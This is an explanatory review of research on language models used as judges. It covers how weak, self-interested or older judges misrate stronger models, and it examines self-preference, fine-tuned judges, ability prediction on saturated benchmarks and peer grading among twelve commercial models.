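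On problems that exactly one of the two models had solved, judges usually recognised the correct solution when it came from the model with higher overall accuracy, and for some pairs Llama 3.1 70B did so almost every time. When the correct solution came from the less accurate model, judging accuracy often fell below 20%. Across pairs, the judge's accuracy rose steadily with the solver's lead in overall accuracy, with a correlation above 0.78.

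This overrates strong models because they get credit for some of their mistakes as well as their successes. Suppose model A is right on 70 of 100 such problems and model B on the other 30, and a judge must name a winner each time. It recognises A's correct solutions 90% of the time and B's only 20% of the time. A then wins 87 comparisons, 63 correctly and 24 by mistake, and its Elo lead is 330 points when it should be 147. The judge ranks the models in the right order but exaggerates the gap between them, whereas compression would shrink it.

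The figures from the experiment don't translate directly into undeserved wins, since a judge could also go wrong by calling both solutions correct. The choice of problems also matters, because if a generally weaker model is the only one to solve a problem, that problem may invite a mistake that stronger models tend to make, and the judge may have made it too. The judge would then side with the stronger model because they share a mistake, rather than because it favours stronger models.

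Stephan and colleagues suspect that writing style influences the verdicts. They could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from simple linguistic features, such as sequences of nouns and verbs, without checking the mathematics. This fits the idea that better models write more convincingly and that judges respond to it. But better models are also right more often, so these features would also predict a careful judge's verdicts to some extent.

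The pattern matters for weak judges because three of the four judges in the main analysis (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 2 27B) were weaker than one of the models they marked. That model, Qwen 2.5 72B, was the best solver in the experiment. Very weak judges contributed little. Gemma 2 2B gave the correct verdict on only 23% to 28% of problems with one correct solution, about the same as picking one of the four verdicts at random.

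### Corrections the judge could not have made

A strong model's extra correct answers tend to come on hard problems, which the judge is least likely to be able to solve. Lin and colleagues compared how well each judge marked questions it had answered correctly itself with how well it marked questions it had got wrong. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% when it had answered the question correctly and 33% when it hadn't. All 11 judges marked better on questions they had answered correctly, on each of the three main test sets.

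The size of the gap is misleading. A judge's F1 score rises when it accepts correct answers, and lenient judges accept most answers. They therefore score well on easy questions, where the evaluated model is usually right, and badly on hard ones, where it is usually wrong. When the researchers separated the two factors, whether the answer being judged was correct affected the score more than the judge's own ability to answer the question. Gemma 3 4B scored 55% on the questions it had got wrong, well above Llama 3.1 405B, because the questions a small model gets wrong include many easy ones.

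Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) ran a cleaner test in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult prompts, mostly on programming and mathematics, and had another model plant errors in them, for instance by reversing a condition or deleting an essential detail. Using four kinds of error, they produced 2,000 flawed answers. A third model then tried to repair each answer twice, once with a hint that explained the fix and once without it.

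When Qwen3-8B did the repairs, only the attempt with the hint succeeded in 574 cases, so a good judge should prefer that attempt. Gemini 3 Flash preferred it 87.7% of the time on errors that Flash could repair without a hint, and 72.2% of the time on errors that it could repair only with one. Every comparison contained one successful and one failed repair, so the mix of right and wrong answers could not have caused this gap, although it could have caused the one in the earlier comparison. Errors that Flash could not repair alone may still be harder to spot for other reasons.

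The labels deserve some trust, but not complete trust. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged which repairs had worked after being shown the hint. On a sample of the planted errors, its verdicts had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81 with those of human annotators.

In the same experiment, a judge ranked the less successful set of repairs higher. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the planted errors with the hint and 86.3% without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging without the hint, preferred the attempt made without it in 37.8% of cases and the attempt made with it in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. Even in the 205 cases where only the attempt with the hint had worked, it picked that attempt just 54.6% of the time.

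This resembles the case of a new model that has knowledge its judge lacks, although the judge here was the more capable model in general. The hint gave the repairing model information that the judge didn't have, and the judge underrated the repairs that used it. Some of the judge's preference for repairs made without the hint may have been fair, because where both repairs worked, the one made without the hint could have improved the answer in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues classified the changes and found a larger share of content corrections in repairs made with the hint, and a larger share of changes to tone and formatting in those made without it. They conclude that the judge rewarded stylistic changes and overlooked genuine corrections.

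Gemini 3.1 Pro, as judge, did get the order right when the difference was large. Qwen3-8B repaired 77.9% of the errors with the hint and 42.7% without it, and Gemini preferred the attempts with the hint by 51.2% to 34.3%. When only one of Qwen's attempts had worked, Gemini picked it 80.8% of the time, while Qwen3-8B, a weaker judge, picked it 67.6% of the time when judging its own attempts.

Together with the mathematics experiment, these results suggest that a weak judge can score a strong model too high or too low. The score is too high when the model's strength shows in clear and confident answers, and too low when its advantage lies in details that the judge cannot check.

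### When one of the answers is the judge's own

A judge that competes against the models it marks can underrate a better rival by preferring its own wrong answers. Suppose exactly one of them is right on each of 100 questions, the rival on 70 and the judge on 30. If the judge prefers all of its own correct answers and half of its wrong ones, it awards itself 30 deserved wins and 35 undeserved ones. The rival gets 35 wins instead of 70 and finishes second. In this example, the order flips once the judge prefers more than about 29% of its own wrong answers.

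*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers to separate deserved wins from undeserved ones. Eleven judges, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of seven other models on competition mathematics (MATH500), the MMLU exam and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

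Models that were better at the tasks chose their own answers more often, and those answers were usually correct. On mathematics problems where one answer was right and the other wrong, Qwen 2.5 72B was correct 96.6% of the time when it preferred its own answer. On the other two tests, the two largest judges, from the Qwen and Llama families, were correct 81% to 89% of the time in such cases. Better solvers were also better judges overall, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the tests.

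When its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, however, Qwen 2.5 72B still preferred its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. On both tests, judges that were more accurate overall had fewer wrong answers, but they preferred those answers to another model's correct one more often.

Both results for Qwen can be true because it was so much better than most of its rivals. The two percentages are consistent if Qwen was right in roughly 96 of every 100 disagreements. If it had favoured itself just as often against a rival that was right in 70 of every 100, only about a third of its choices in its own favour would have been correct. The finding that self-preference is mostly justified therefore applies to strong judges marking weaker models. The 86% figure matters more when the judge is marking a better model, though it may not be the same in that case, since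 a better model might also explain its answers more persuasively.

Some of that 86% is unrelated to who wrote the answer. A judge that got a question wrong may mistake the wrong answer for the right one, and would then prefer it from any model. Measuring self-preference properly requires a second comparison on the same questions, in which the judge chooses between the correct answer and another model's wrong answer. If it still picks the wrong answer 80% of the time, authorship can account for only 6 of the 86 percentage points.

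The repair experiment shows that much of a judge's error can be unrelated to authorship. In the 205 cases where only one of Gemini 3 Flash's two repairs worked, Flash picked the working one 54.4% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an outside judge, did about as well, at 54.6%. Flash had written both repairs, so self-preference could not have affected its choice. A high error rate on answers that a judge could not produce is therefore weak evidence of self-preference.

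Chen and colleagues also found that judges preferred their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict than when they gave a verdict alone. Models trained to produce long chains of reasoning showed this preference least often. This would be expected if many of the errors came from failing to rework the problem, though extra reasoning could also reduce a real bias towards familiar answers.

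The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since the underrated rival loses the comparison either way. Excluding every verdict in which a judge marks its own answer removes any favour due to authorship, but a second judge that has made the same mistake can still reject the rival's correct answer for the same reason.

### What the direction depends on

A judge that marks one answer at a time scores a model too low if it rejects more good answers than it accepts bad ones, and too high if it does the opposite. A typical judge from the programming study would underrate a model with a true score of 97% by only 1.6 points. If that model's answers were harder to follow, so that the judge accepted only 90% of the good ones, the score would be 7.5 points too low. Overlooked mistakes could add at most 3 points to the score, because only 3% of the model's answers are wrong.

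Judges' leniency with models that often fail is therefore weak evidence of how they will treat a model that rarely fails. Whether they mark the strongest models too low or too high depends mostly on p, the share of good answers they accept, and p can change with the prompt as well as the judge. When Lin and colleagues had judges answer each question first and then use their own answer as the reference, the question-by-question correlation between marking and solving performance rose by about 0.35 on average. The researchers warn that a judge's own mistakes can then carry over into its verdicts, so even a lenient judge could start to underrate models that solve problems it cannot.

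In pairwise judging, a judge cannot be lenient to both models, because every undeserved win for one is an undeserved loss for the other. Whether a weak judge marks the stronger model too high or too low depends on whether it can detect what makes the stronger answer better. It may treat a convincing style as a sign of correctness and exaggerate the stronger model's lead, or it may miss a correction that it could not have made itself and rank the weaker model higher.

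To find out whether a judge marks a new model too low or too high, an evaluator can start with a sample of the model's correct answers and count how many the judge rejects. If the model's true score is near 97% and the judge rejects more than about 3% of its correct answers, the judged score will be too low even if the judge accepts every wrong answer.

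## Judges from an older generation marking newer models

An operator who keeps the same judge long enough will end up using it on models released after it. Replacing the judge can change the scores even when the answers stay the same, as Yang, Hou and Yang point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026). The case for keeping an old judge depends on how well it marks newer answers. In one experiment, judges trained on older models' answers were slightly worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the answers came from newer models, but so were judges with no such training. In another, judges from the previous half-year usually estimated the ability of newer models well, but badly underrated the first reasoning models in mathematics.

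### Training judges on older answers

Developers often fine-tune a small language model on examples of judging so that it can serve as a cheaper judge than a large general-purpose model. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how such judges handle answers from models newer than the judges' training data in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*.

They divided nine open models into two groups by accuracy on DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. The weaker group (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Ministral 8B) solved between 17% and 26% of the problems. The stronger group (Qwen 2.5 7B and 32B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B) solved between 42% and 50%. On the MMLU-Pro exam, the weaker group scored 35% to 43% and the stronger group scored 56% to 69%. The groups differ less clearly in age, since the stronger group's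 Qwen 2.5 models came out in September 2024, a month before the weaker group's Ministral 8B.

Each model answered every question 20 times. The researchers then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, and the judge had to pick the better one. It saw each pair in both orders and scored only if it chose the correct answer both times, so a judge that guessed at random would score 25%. The older and newer models answered the same test questions, none of which appeared in the judge's training.

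The judges started out as Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B or Mistral Small 24B. None of them trained on its own answers. GPT-4o supplied the training examples by writing several judgements of each pair, each with an explanation and a verdict, and the answer key showed which verdicts were right. The researchers used three training recipes:

- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learns to reproduce correct judgements.
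- In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the judge sees a correct and an incorrect judgement of the same pair, and learns to make the correct one more likely relative to the other.
- The combined recipe pursues both goals at once, with equal weight.

Two measures summarise the results:

FutureProof = old judge's accuracy on newer answers − old judge's accuracy on older answers

RefreshAdvantage = retrained judge's accuracy on newer answers − old judge's accuracy on newer answers

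Here the "old judge" was trained on answers from the weaker group, and the "retrained judge" was trained anew from the same base model on answers from the stronger group. With the combined recipe, for example, the old Mistral Small judge was right on 71.4% of the older pairs but only 65.2% of the newer ones, a FutureProof of −6.2 points. The retrained judge was right on 71.1% of the newer pairs, a RefreshAdvantage of 5.9 points.

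The table gives the results on DeepScaleR in percentage points. The last column compares the retrained judge with the old one on older answers.

| Base model | Training | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | Effect of retraining on older answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | −3.0 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Combined | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
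| Ministral 8B | None | −4.7 | – | – |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Ministral 8B | Combined | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | None | −2.7 | – | – |
| Mistral Small 24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Combined | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

All nine trained judges were less accurate on newer answers than on older ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that judges trained on older answers struggle with newer, stronger models. But most of the loss was already present in the untrained models, which averaged 3.5 points lower on newer answers, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. Training on older answers raised accuracy by about 19 points on both older and newer answers, so the benefit carried over almost completely.

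One possible reason is that stronger models make subtler mistakes. Retraining judges on newer answers always helped them mark those answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, although the gains from SFT alone were small. After retraining, eight of the nine judges were more accurate on newer answers than on older ones.

The losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where the researchers trained only Ministral and Mistral Small. The old judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer answers, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. The untrained versions had lost 1.3 and 1.4 points, so here too there is little sign that outdated training caused the losses.

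### What happens to older answers after retraining

An operator who wants old and new models on one leaderboard also needs the retrained judge to handle the old answers. On DeepScaleR, retraining changed accuracy on older answers by between −3.3 and +2.1 points. The average was a loss of 1.1 points, compared with an average gain of 4.1 on newer answers. On MMLU-Pro, the change on older answers was between −0.2 and +1.4 points. On accuracy alone, replacing the old judge was usually worthwhile. But the two judges may make different mistakes, so similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar scores.

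Singh and colleagues also tried continuing to train the old DPO judges on newer answers, which takes less compute than retraining from scratch. This raised accuracy on newer answers by 3.3 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral Small, and did not raise it for Ministral. All three updated judges remained about 4 points behind the judges trained on newer answers from the start. Their accuracy table therefore shows that retraining from scratch still offers a substantial benefit, although the researchers take the small gains from continued training to mean that it no longer does.

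The updated judges came closer to treating both generations equally, partly because they became less accurate on older answers. Mistral Small's FutureProof improved from −3.2 to −0.8, mostly because its accuracy on older answers fell by 1.7 points. FutureProof is the difference in accuracy between newer and older answers, so a judge can improve on it by getting worse at judging older ones.

New questions caused a larger loss than new models. Trained judges were usually less accurate on questions they had never seen than on training questions paired with fresh answers. The largest drop on DeepScaleR was 10.2 points. The untrained models did about equally well on both sets, so this loss came from training. An operator who adds new questions to a benchmark may therefore have more reason to check a trained judge than one who only adds new models.

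### Worse discrimination is a different problem from underrating

Both answers in every pair came from the same model, so these results don't show whether older judges mark newer models down. A judge made a mistake if it chose the wrong answer or changed its choice when the order of the answers changed.

The effect on a score would depend on which kind of mistake became more common. A judge that accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 90% of bad ones (p = q = 0.9) would give a score of 82% to a model whose true score is 90%. If the judge accepted only 85% of the new model's good answers, the score would fall to 77.5%. If it instead rejected only 85% of the bad ones, the score would rise to 82.5%. Either change would make the judge equally worse at separating good answers from bad.

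The selection of questions also limits how much the test can show about very strong models. A question counted for a model only if the model both succeeded and failed at least once in 20 attempts. This rule excluded many easy questions for the stronger models because they solved them every time, and a model that solved nearly everything would have had hardly any pairs to judge.

The results may not apply to the large general-purpose models that often serve as judges. Huang, Bu and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that trained judges could beat GPT-4 on tests resembling their training data but generalised less well. However, Mistral Small's performance fell about as much on newer answers as that of the two 8B judges, even though it solved far more of the problems itself, so a somewhat more capable judge is not necessarily better prepared for newer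 answers.

### Estimating ability from questions that every leading model solves

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that nearly half of the benchmarks it studied were saturated, so their scores no longer separate the best models. The way a newer model solves an easy question may still show that it is more capable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (Hamada, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an older judge could use such differences to predict how newer models would do on harder questions.

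They grouped models by half-year, from 2023 to early 2026, and treated each group in turn as newly released. The models from the group before served as reference models, whose abilities were already known. The experiment covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, although the last two had data only for the most recent periods. For each prediction, the procedure was as follows:

1. The three strongest reference models divide the questions. A question counts as saturated if all three solve it, and as unsaturated if at least one fails.
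2. The researchers sample up to 100 saturated questions across a range of difficulty, and keep only the correct solutions.
3. A judge reads two correct solutions to the same question and says which came from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders.
4. Comparisons between reference models show how strongly the judge's preferences respond to known differences in ability.
5. Comparisons between a new model and the reference models then give a prediction of the new model's ability.
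6. The researchers check the prediction against the new model's results on the unsaturated questions, which the judge never sees.

The researchers considered the same three strongest reference models as judges and chose the one whose verdicts best predicted the ability of a reference model left out of the calibration. They measured ability with item response theory. On a free-response question with a typical slope of 1, one more unit of ability might raise a model's chance of success from 50% to 73%.

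The calibration assumes a straight-line relationship between the judge's preferences and differences in ability:

ln(wins / losses) = k × (ability of model A − ability of model B)

The wins and losses count how often the judge preferred each model's solutions, and k measures the judge's sensitivity to differences in ability. Suppose the judge prefers the stronger of two reference models in 75% of comparisons when they are one unit of ability apart. The ratio of wins to losses is 3, so k is ln 3, about 1.1. If a new model wins 90% of its comparisons with a reference model, the ratio is 9. Since ln 9 is twice ln 3, the method places the new model two units above that reference model.

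The method adds one to each count to avoid infinite values, and averages the estimates across reference models and benchmarks. It gives more weight to benchmarks where the judge's preferences followed ability more closely. It also pulls the result towards the average ability of the reference models, especially when the comparisons carry little information.

### How well the older judges did

Hamada and colleagues measured error as the squared difference between predicted and measured ability, averaged over the new models. Their baseline predicted that every new model would match the average reference model. Across the 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the baseline had an error of 1.37 and the pairwise judges had an error of 0.26, 5.3 times smaller. The judges' predictions were typically off by about half a unit of ability, compared with 1.2 units for the baseline.

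The other methods worked less well. Measuring features of the text, such as length, tool calls and the frequency of words expressing doubt, gave an error of 0.86. Having judges rate solutions one at a time from 1 to 10 gave an error of 1.01, as did using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers.

The baseline was easy to beat because it assumed no progress between half-years. The published ability estimates suggest that the average advance from one group to the next caused more than half of the baseline's error. A forecast that allowed for the usual rate of progress would have been a harder test. Still, the judges recovered real information from answers that were all correct.

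Older models could judge newer ones even when the newer ones were stronger. In mathematics, DeepSeek R1-0528 judged eight models from late 2025, at least five of which were stronger overall. The error was 0.27, compared with 2.23 for the baseline. In general, the error of pairwise judging did not grow measurably as new models surpassed the strongest reference model by more, whereas the other methods' error did. The number of models was small, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

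In one published example, Kimi K2 Thinking compared correct answers to a physics question by gpt-oss-20b and the much stronger GLM-5.2. It preferred GLM-5.2's answer whichever came first, because GLM-5.2 had derived the result instead of recalling it. Kimi didn't mention in either verdict that the derivation contained a false statement about a sum. When it rated the answers separately, it gave both 6 out of 10. Kimi picked the stronger model because it gave a derivation, but didn't check that derivation carefully. This cue would stop working if weaker models learned to write longer derivations.

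Hamada and colleagues report that it made little difference which of the three strong candidates acted as judge. Switching judges changed the error on a given task by a median of 0.30, while the median advantage over the baseline was 1.09, so pairwise judging stayed ahead whichever judge they used. But 0.30 is larger than the average error of 0.26, so the choice of judge could considerably affect an individual prediction. The candidates were the three best models of their period, so the study doesn't show how a much weaker judge would have done.

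Pairwise judging also beat the baseline in coding on six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The judges did not see any model's reasoning in this comparison, because companies usually keep it hidden.

### Where the predictions failed

Pairwise judging was less reliable in science and mathematics, where the data go back further. The table shows the errors of pairwise judging and the baseline for each group of new models.

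| New models from | Science, baseline | Science, judge | Mathematics, baseline | Mathematics, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.65 | 0.11 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Late 2024 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Early 2025 | 1.16 | 0.65 | 3.41 | 3.97 |
| Late 2025 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 2.23 | 0.27 |
| Early 2026 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

In four of the ten cases, the judge did not improve on the baseline. Two were ties, possibly because the method gave the comparisons so little weight that it fell back on the average of the reference models. In one of these ties, mathematics in early 2024, the best available judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo. The judge did worse than the baseline in mathematics in early 2025 and early 2026, so the failures were not confined to early judges.

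The gain was statistically clear only in coding and cybersecurity. Those tasks take many steps, including tool calls and corrections, so two successful attempts can look very different. Correct answers to science questions are often short, which leaves a judge less to compare.

The results also depend on how strictly one defines a saturated question. The main definition includes some questions that weaker models failed. When Hamada and colleagues kept only questions that every model in the comparison had solved, the judge's error rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's. In science it was 118%, so the judge no longer helped. The stricter rule moved the harder questions from the judge's material into the set used to measure ability, so the change has more than one cause.

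Extra comparisons did not always reduce the error either. In mathematics in early 2026, the error grew as the judge saw more questions. Random mistakes would tend to cancel out, so this suggests the judge's preferences were consistently biased.

### Why judges underrated the first reasoning models

Pairwise judging failed most in mathematics in early 2025, when the new group included reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was a model from late 2024 that had not been trained to do this. The error was 0.24 for three new models that also lacked this training, among them Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3-0324, and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and MiniMax M1.

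All five predictions were too low, by 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability. On a question with the typical slope used above, an error of 2.5 units would make a model with a 50% chance of success appear to have a chance of about 8%. The order of the new models was probably wrong too. The reasoning models had higher overall ability than the other three, but underestimates of this size would rank most of them below those three.

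Hamada and colleagues suggest that reasoning models changed how a solution's appearance relates to the ability of the model that wrote it. For example, hesitation and false starts on an easy problem might indicate weakness in an older model but be normal for a reasoning model. To test whether the extra text misled the judge, the researchers removed the reasoning and repeated the comparisons. The error fell from 6.20 to 3.37. With only five models, this reduction was not statistically clear (p = 0.16), and the remaining error was still far above 0.24. The visible reasoning may have contributed to the error, but it cannot explain all of it.

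The error could come from the judge's preferences or from the calibration, which was based on the assumption that those preferences meant the same for reasoning models as for older ones. If the calibration were the only problem, the judge would have preferred the reasoning models' solutions, but the formula would have underestimated their lead. The published errors rule out this explanation for at least one model.

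The baseline's average error over the eight new models was 3.41, for a total of 27.3. Even if all of that error came from the five reasoning models, their average would be about 5.5, less than the judge's 6.20. Since the judge's predictions were all too low, it must have placed at least one reasoning model below the average reference model. The method uses only benchmarks on which k is positive, so a model that wins most of its comparisons cannot be placed below that average. The judge must therefore have preferred, on balance, the older models' solutions to those of at least one reasoning model. A different positive k would have changed the size of that mistake but not its direction.

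Results with other judges support this reading. When Hamada and colleagues averaged the predictions of Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and Phi-4, using the same reference models, the error over all eight models fell from 3.97 to 2.75, beating the baseline. They had chosen Llama as the judge because it best predicted the abilities of older models, but its accuracy on those models was a poor indicator of how it would judge a new kind of model.

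Calibration on older models also caused problems. The method that counts text features uses no judge, only a formula fitted to the reference models. Its error was 578 on the mathematics models of early 2025 and 38 on the science models of the same period. Longer texts and visible reasoning put the new models far outside the range on which the researchers had fitted the formula. In the pairwise method, calibration could not have caused a preference for the wrong solutions, but it did not reveal one either, because the researchers had tested the judge only on models of the older type.

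In science, an older judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, rated the same eight new models more accurately, with an error of 0.65 against 1.16 for the baseline. So a judge that predates reasoning models does not underrate them on every task. Reasoning had improved mathematical ability especially sharply, so a judge had more improvement to miss in mathematics.

Separating the two causes fully would require a later reasoning model to judge the same solutions, with the reference models still drawn from late 2024. If the error disappeared, the old judge was the cause; otherwise it was the reference models or the method. The experiment always chose its judge from among the reference models, so both changed together. By late 2025 the judges and the reference models both included reasoning models, and the error in mathematics fell to 0.27.

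### Distance in time, in either direction

If a judge fails mainly because newer models are stronger, it should judge older, weaker ones more accurately. Hamada and colleagues tested this in science by keeping the reference models fixed and predicting the abilities of both newer and older models. The average error was 0.14 for models one half-year away and 0.59 for models two half-years away. At the same distance, errors did not clearly differ between older and newer models. This suggests that unfamiliarity may hurt the predictions more than a lack of ability does, at least in science.

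The error grew much larger over longer periods. For science models from early 2026, it was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025 and 10.39 with those from 2023. Assuming that every new model matched the average model of late 2025 gave an error of 0.45, slightly lower than 0.47. In this case, a judge and reference models from half a year earlier were no more useful than knowing that average.

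## Twelve models grade one another

An operator who doesn't want to choose a judge can have all the evaluated models grade one another. The best model is then graded only by weaker models, and the worst only by stronger ones. In *PeerRank*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) tried this on twelve commercial models from nine providers, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Their method, which they now call Agents-as-Peers, needs no human graders or answer key. The scores tracked true accuracy well across the whole pool, but they don't establish the order of the leading models. To guard against self-preference, they excluded each model's grades for itself, which introduced two small distortions.

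### How the models set and marked the exam

Each model wrote 35 questions on general knowledge, reasoning, current events, creative tasks and practical advice, for a total of 420. All twelve then answered every question in up to 200 words. For current events, the researchers added web extracts to the prompt, using the same search service for every model. Each judge saw the answers to a question side by side and scored each with a whole number from 1 to 10, without web access. Eleven outside judges for each of the 5,040 answers should have produced 55,440 verdicts, not counting self-scores, but some are missing. For the seven models whose counts the paper lists, between 91% and 93% of the verdicts arrived.

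The models marked everything three times:

| Condition | Order of the answers | Names of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle only | Random | Visible |
| Blind only | Fixed | Hidden |
| Shuffle and blind | Random | Hidden |

The ranking comes from the third condition. Comparing it with the first shows the effect of names, and comparing it with the second shows the effect of position. An answer in first place gained 0.39 points on average, and one in ninth place lost 0.12. Better-known models also scored higher when judges could see their names. Shuffling spreads the position effect over all the models without removing it from any single verdict. Hiding names may be less effective, because a judge can still recognise a model's style.

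On average, models scored 0.04 points higher on questions they had written. Individual differences ranged from +0.41 for Gemini 3 Pro to −0.47 for Grok 4.1 Fast, but these combine any advantage from answering one's own questions with the difficulty of those questions, since a model that writes easy questions will do better on its own than on the rest. Difficulty cancels out in the average over all twelve authors. Even Gemini's 0.41 applies to only a twelfth of the questions, so it adds 0.03 points to the overall score.

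A human annotator found only 346 distinct tasks among the exam's 420 questions. Six models wrote the same puzzle about five machines making five widgets, and five asked for the capital of Australia. On factual and reasoning questions, judges mostly gave high marks and agreed with one another, so these questions did little to separate the best models.

### What a high correlation leaves open

The 420 questions have no answer key, so Margalit and colleagues repeated the peer grading on two tests that do. On 264 questions from TruthfulQA, each model chose an option and justified it in two or three sentences. Across the twelve models, peer scores correlated with accuracy at 0.904. On 611 medium and hard problems from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the correlation was 0.873.

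Twelve models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The usual 95% intervals run from about 0.69 to 0.97 for TruthfulQA and from 0.60 to 0.96 for GSM8K. In a pool that mixes strong and weak models, the correlation can also be high even when the order at the top is completely wrong. If the judges ranked the bottom eight models perfectly but reversed the top four, the rank correlation, which compares only the models' places, would still be 0.93. The actual rank correlations were lower, at 0.881 for TruthfulQA and 0.763 for GSM8K.

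A correlation can't reveal underrating either, because it stays the same if every mark is too low by the same amount. Comparing the marks with accuracy doesn't help, because a mark of 8 out of 10 for quality does not mean that 80% of the answers are right.

Even the same verdicts can produce different rankings. When Margalit and colleagues converted them into 254,195 pairwise results and computed Elo ratings, the rank correlation between the ratings and the mean scores was only 0.755, meaning that a model typically shifted by more than two places. The Elo procedure probably contributed to this, because it uses a setting from chess that lets each match move a rating by up to 32 points. With steps that large, a rating keeps fluctuating by roughly 50 points however many matches the model plays.

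Caura.ai, which employs three of the researchers, has since published smaller runs of the same method. In *Opus 5 won. Fable 5 forfeited* (2026), five models answered 100 questions. Kimi K3 finished two Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 5, although Kimi won 55.6% of its comparisons and Opus won 73.5%. Each pair of models had about the same number of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit to all the results at once should have put Opus first.

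The leader can also depend on how the evaluator treats failures, such as whether a refusal counts as a bad answer. *Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (2026) covers ten models and 200 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest mean score (8.48), ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 (8.44) and Claude Fable 5 (8.35), but Fable had the highest win rate (67.1%, against 65.1% for Opus). Fable left six answers blank, and judges gave these about 1 point each. A blank answer loses a head-to-head comparison just as a slightly worse answer would, but it lowers the score for that question by seven or eight points when the mean is calculated. Without the six blanks, Fable's mean would be about 8.58, enough for first place.

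On AutoBench, a leaderboard on which 21 models served as judges, Gemini 3 Pro came third behind GPT-5.1 and GPT-5, despite scoring 91% on MMLU-Pro. AutoBench's developers suspect that it ranked third because weaker judges missed the subtleties of its answers. But MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam, which tests different skills from open questions, so Gemini could also have deserved third place.

### Peer marks, self-marks and agreement

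Self-scores followed accuracy much less closely than peer scores did, with a correlation of 0.538 on TruthfulQA. Margalit and colleagues conclude that models are much better at judging their peers than themselves, but the comparison is uneven. A peer score averages eleven judges, so differences in their severity largely cancel out. A self-score reflects the full severity of one judge, and that judge is different for each model. If accurate models also tend to mark strictly, their self-scores will be too low relative to the others, which weakens the correlation further. A fairer test would compare self-scores with the marks of one randomly chosen outside judge per model.

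The judges agreed moderately well, with the correlation between two judges' marks averaging 0.609 over all 66 pairs. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, the mean marks of eleven such judges would have a correlation of about 0.94 with those of a similar panel. But a mistake that most judges share also counts as agreement, so a reproducible mark can still be wrong. The average can also hide clusters of judges that agree more closely with one another. In the five-model run, the correlations among Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 were about 0.85 to 0.88, while the correlation between GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 was 0.56.

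Current events received the lowest marks and caused the most disagreement. Margalit and colleagues suggest conflicting search results or invented details as the reason. However, the answering models had web extracts and the judges did not, and the judges had instructions to penalise confident details that lacked support. A judge with no record of a recent event may mistake a correct account of it for an invention, so some of these answers may have received lower marks than they deserved. The human audit limits how many answers this could affect, since only 35 of the 77 current-events questions had a definite answer that required live information. Giving judges the same extracts would show how much of the disagreement remains.

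### Why the best model gives the lowest marks

Models with higher peer scores tended to give lower marks to others, with a correlation of −0.685. An earlier version of the paper reported −0.755 and suggested that stronger models may apply tighter standards. The current version warns that stricter judges are not necessarily more accurate. Part of the correlation is also arithmetic and would appear even if all judges were equally strict.

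Suppose that all twelve judges are equally severe and make no mistakes. The best model marks a pool that lacks the best answers, because those are its own. The worst model marks a pool that lacks the worst. If S is the sum of all twelve peer scores and Pᵢ is the peer score of model i, then

average mark given by model i = (S − Pᵢ) / 11

If all twelve models graded with equal severity, each extra point in a model's own score would lower the average mark it gives by 1/11, or about 0.09 points. The correlation between the two would be exactly −1 because the relationship is linear, so a strong correlation can come from a tiny effect. In the main study, GPT-5.2 had a peer score of about 8.66 and Grok 4.1 Fast had about 7.67. With equal severity, the average mark GPT-5.2 gives would be only 0.09 points lower than the average Grok gives.

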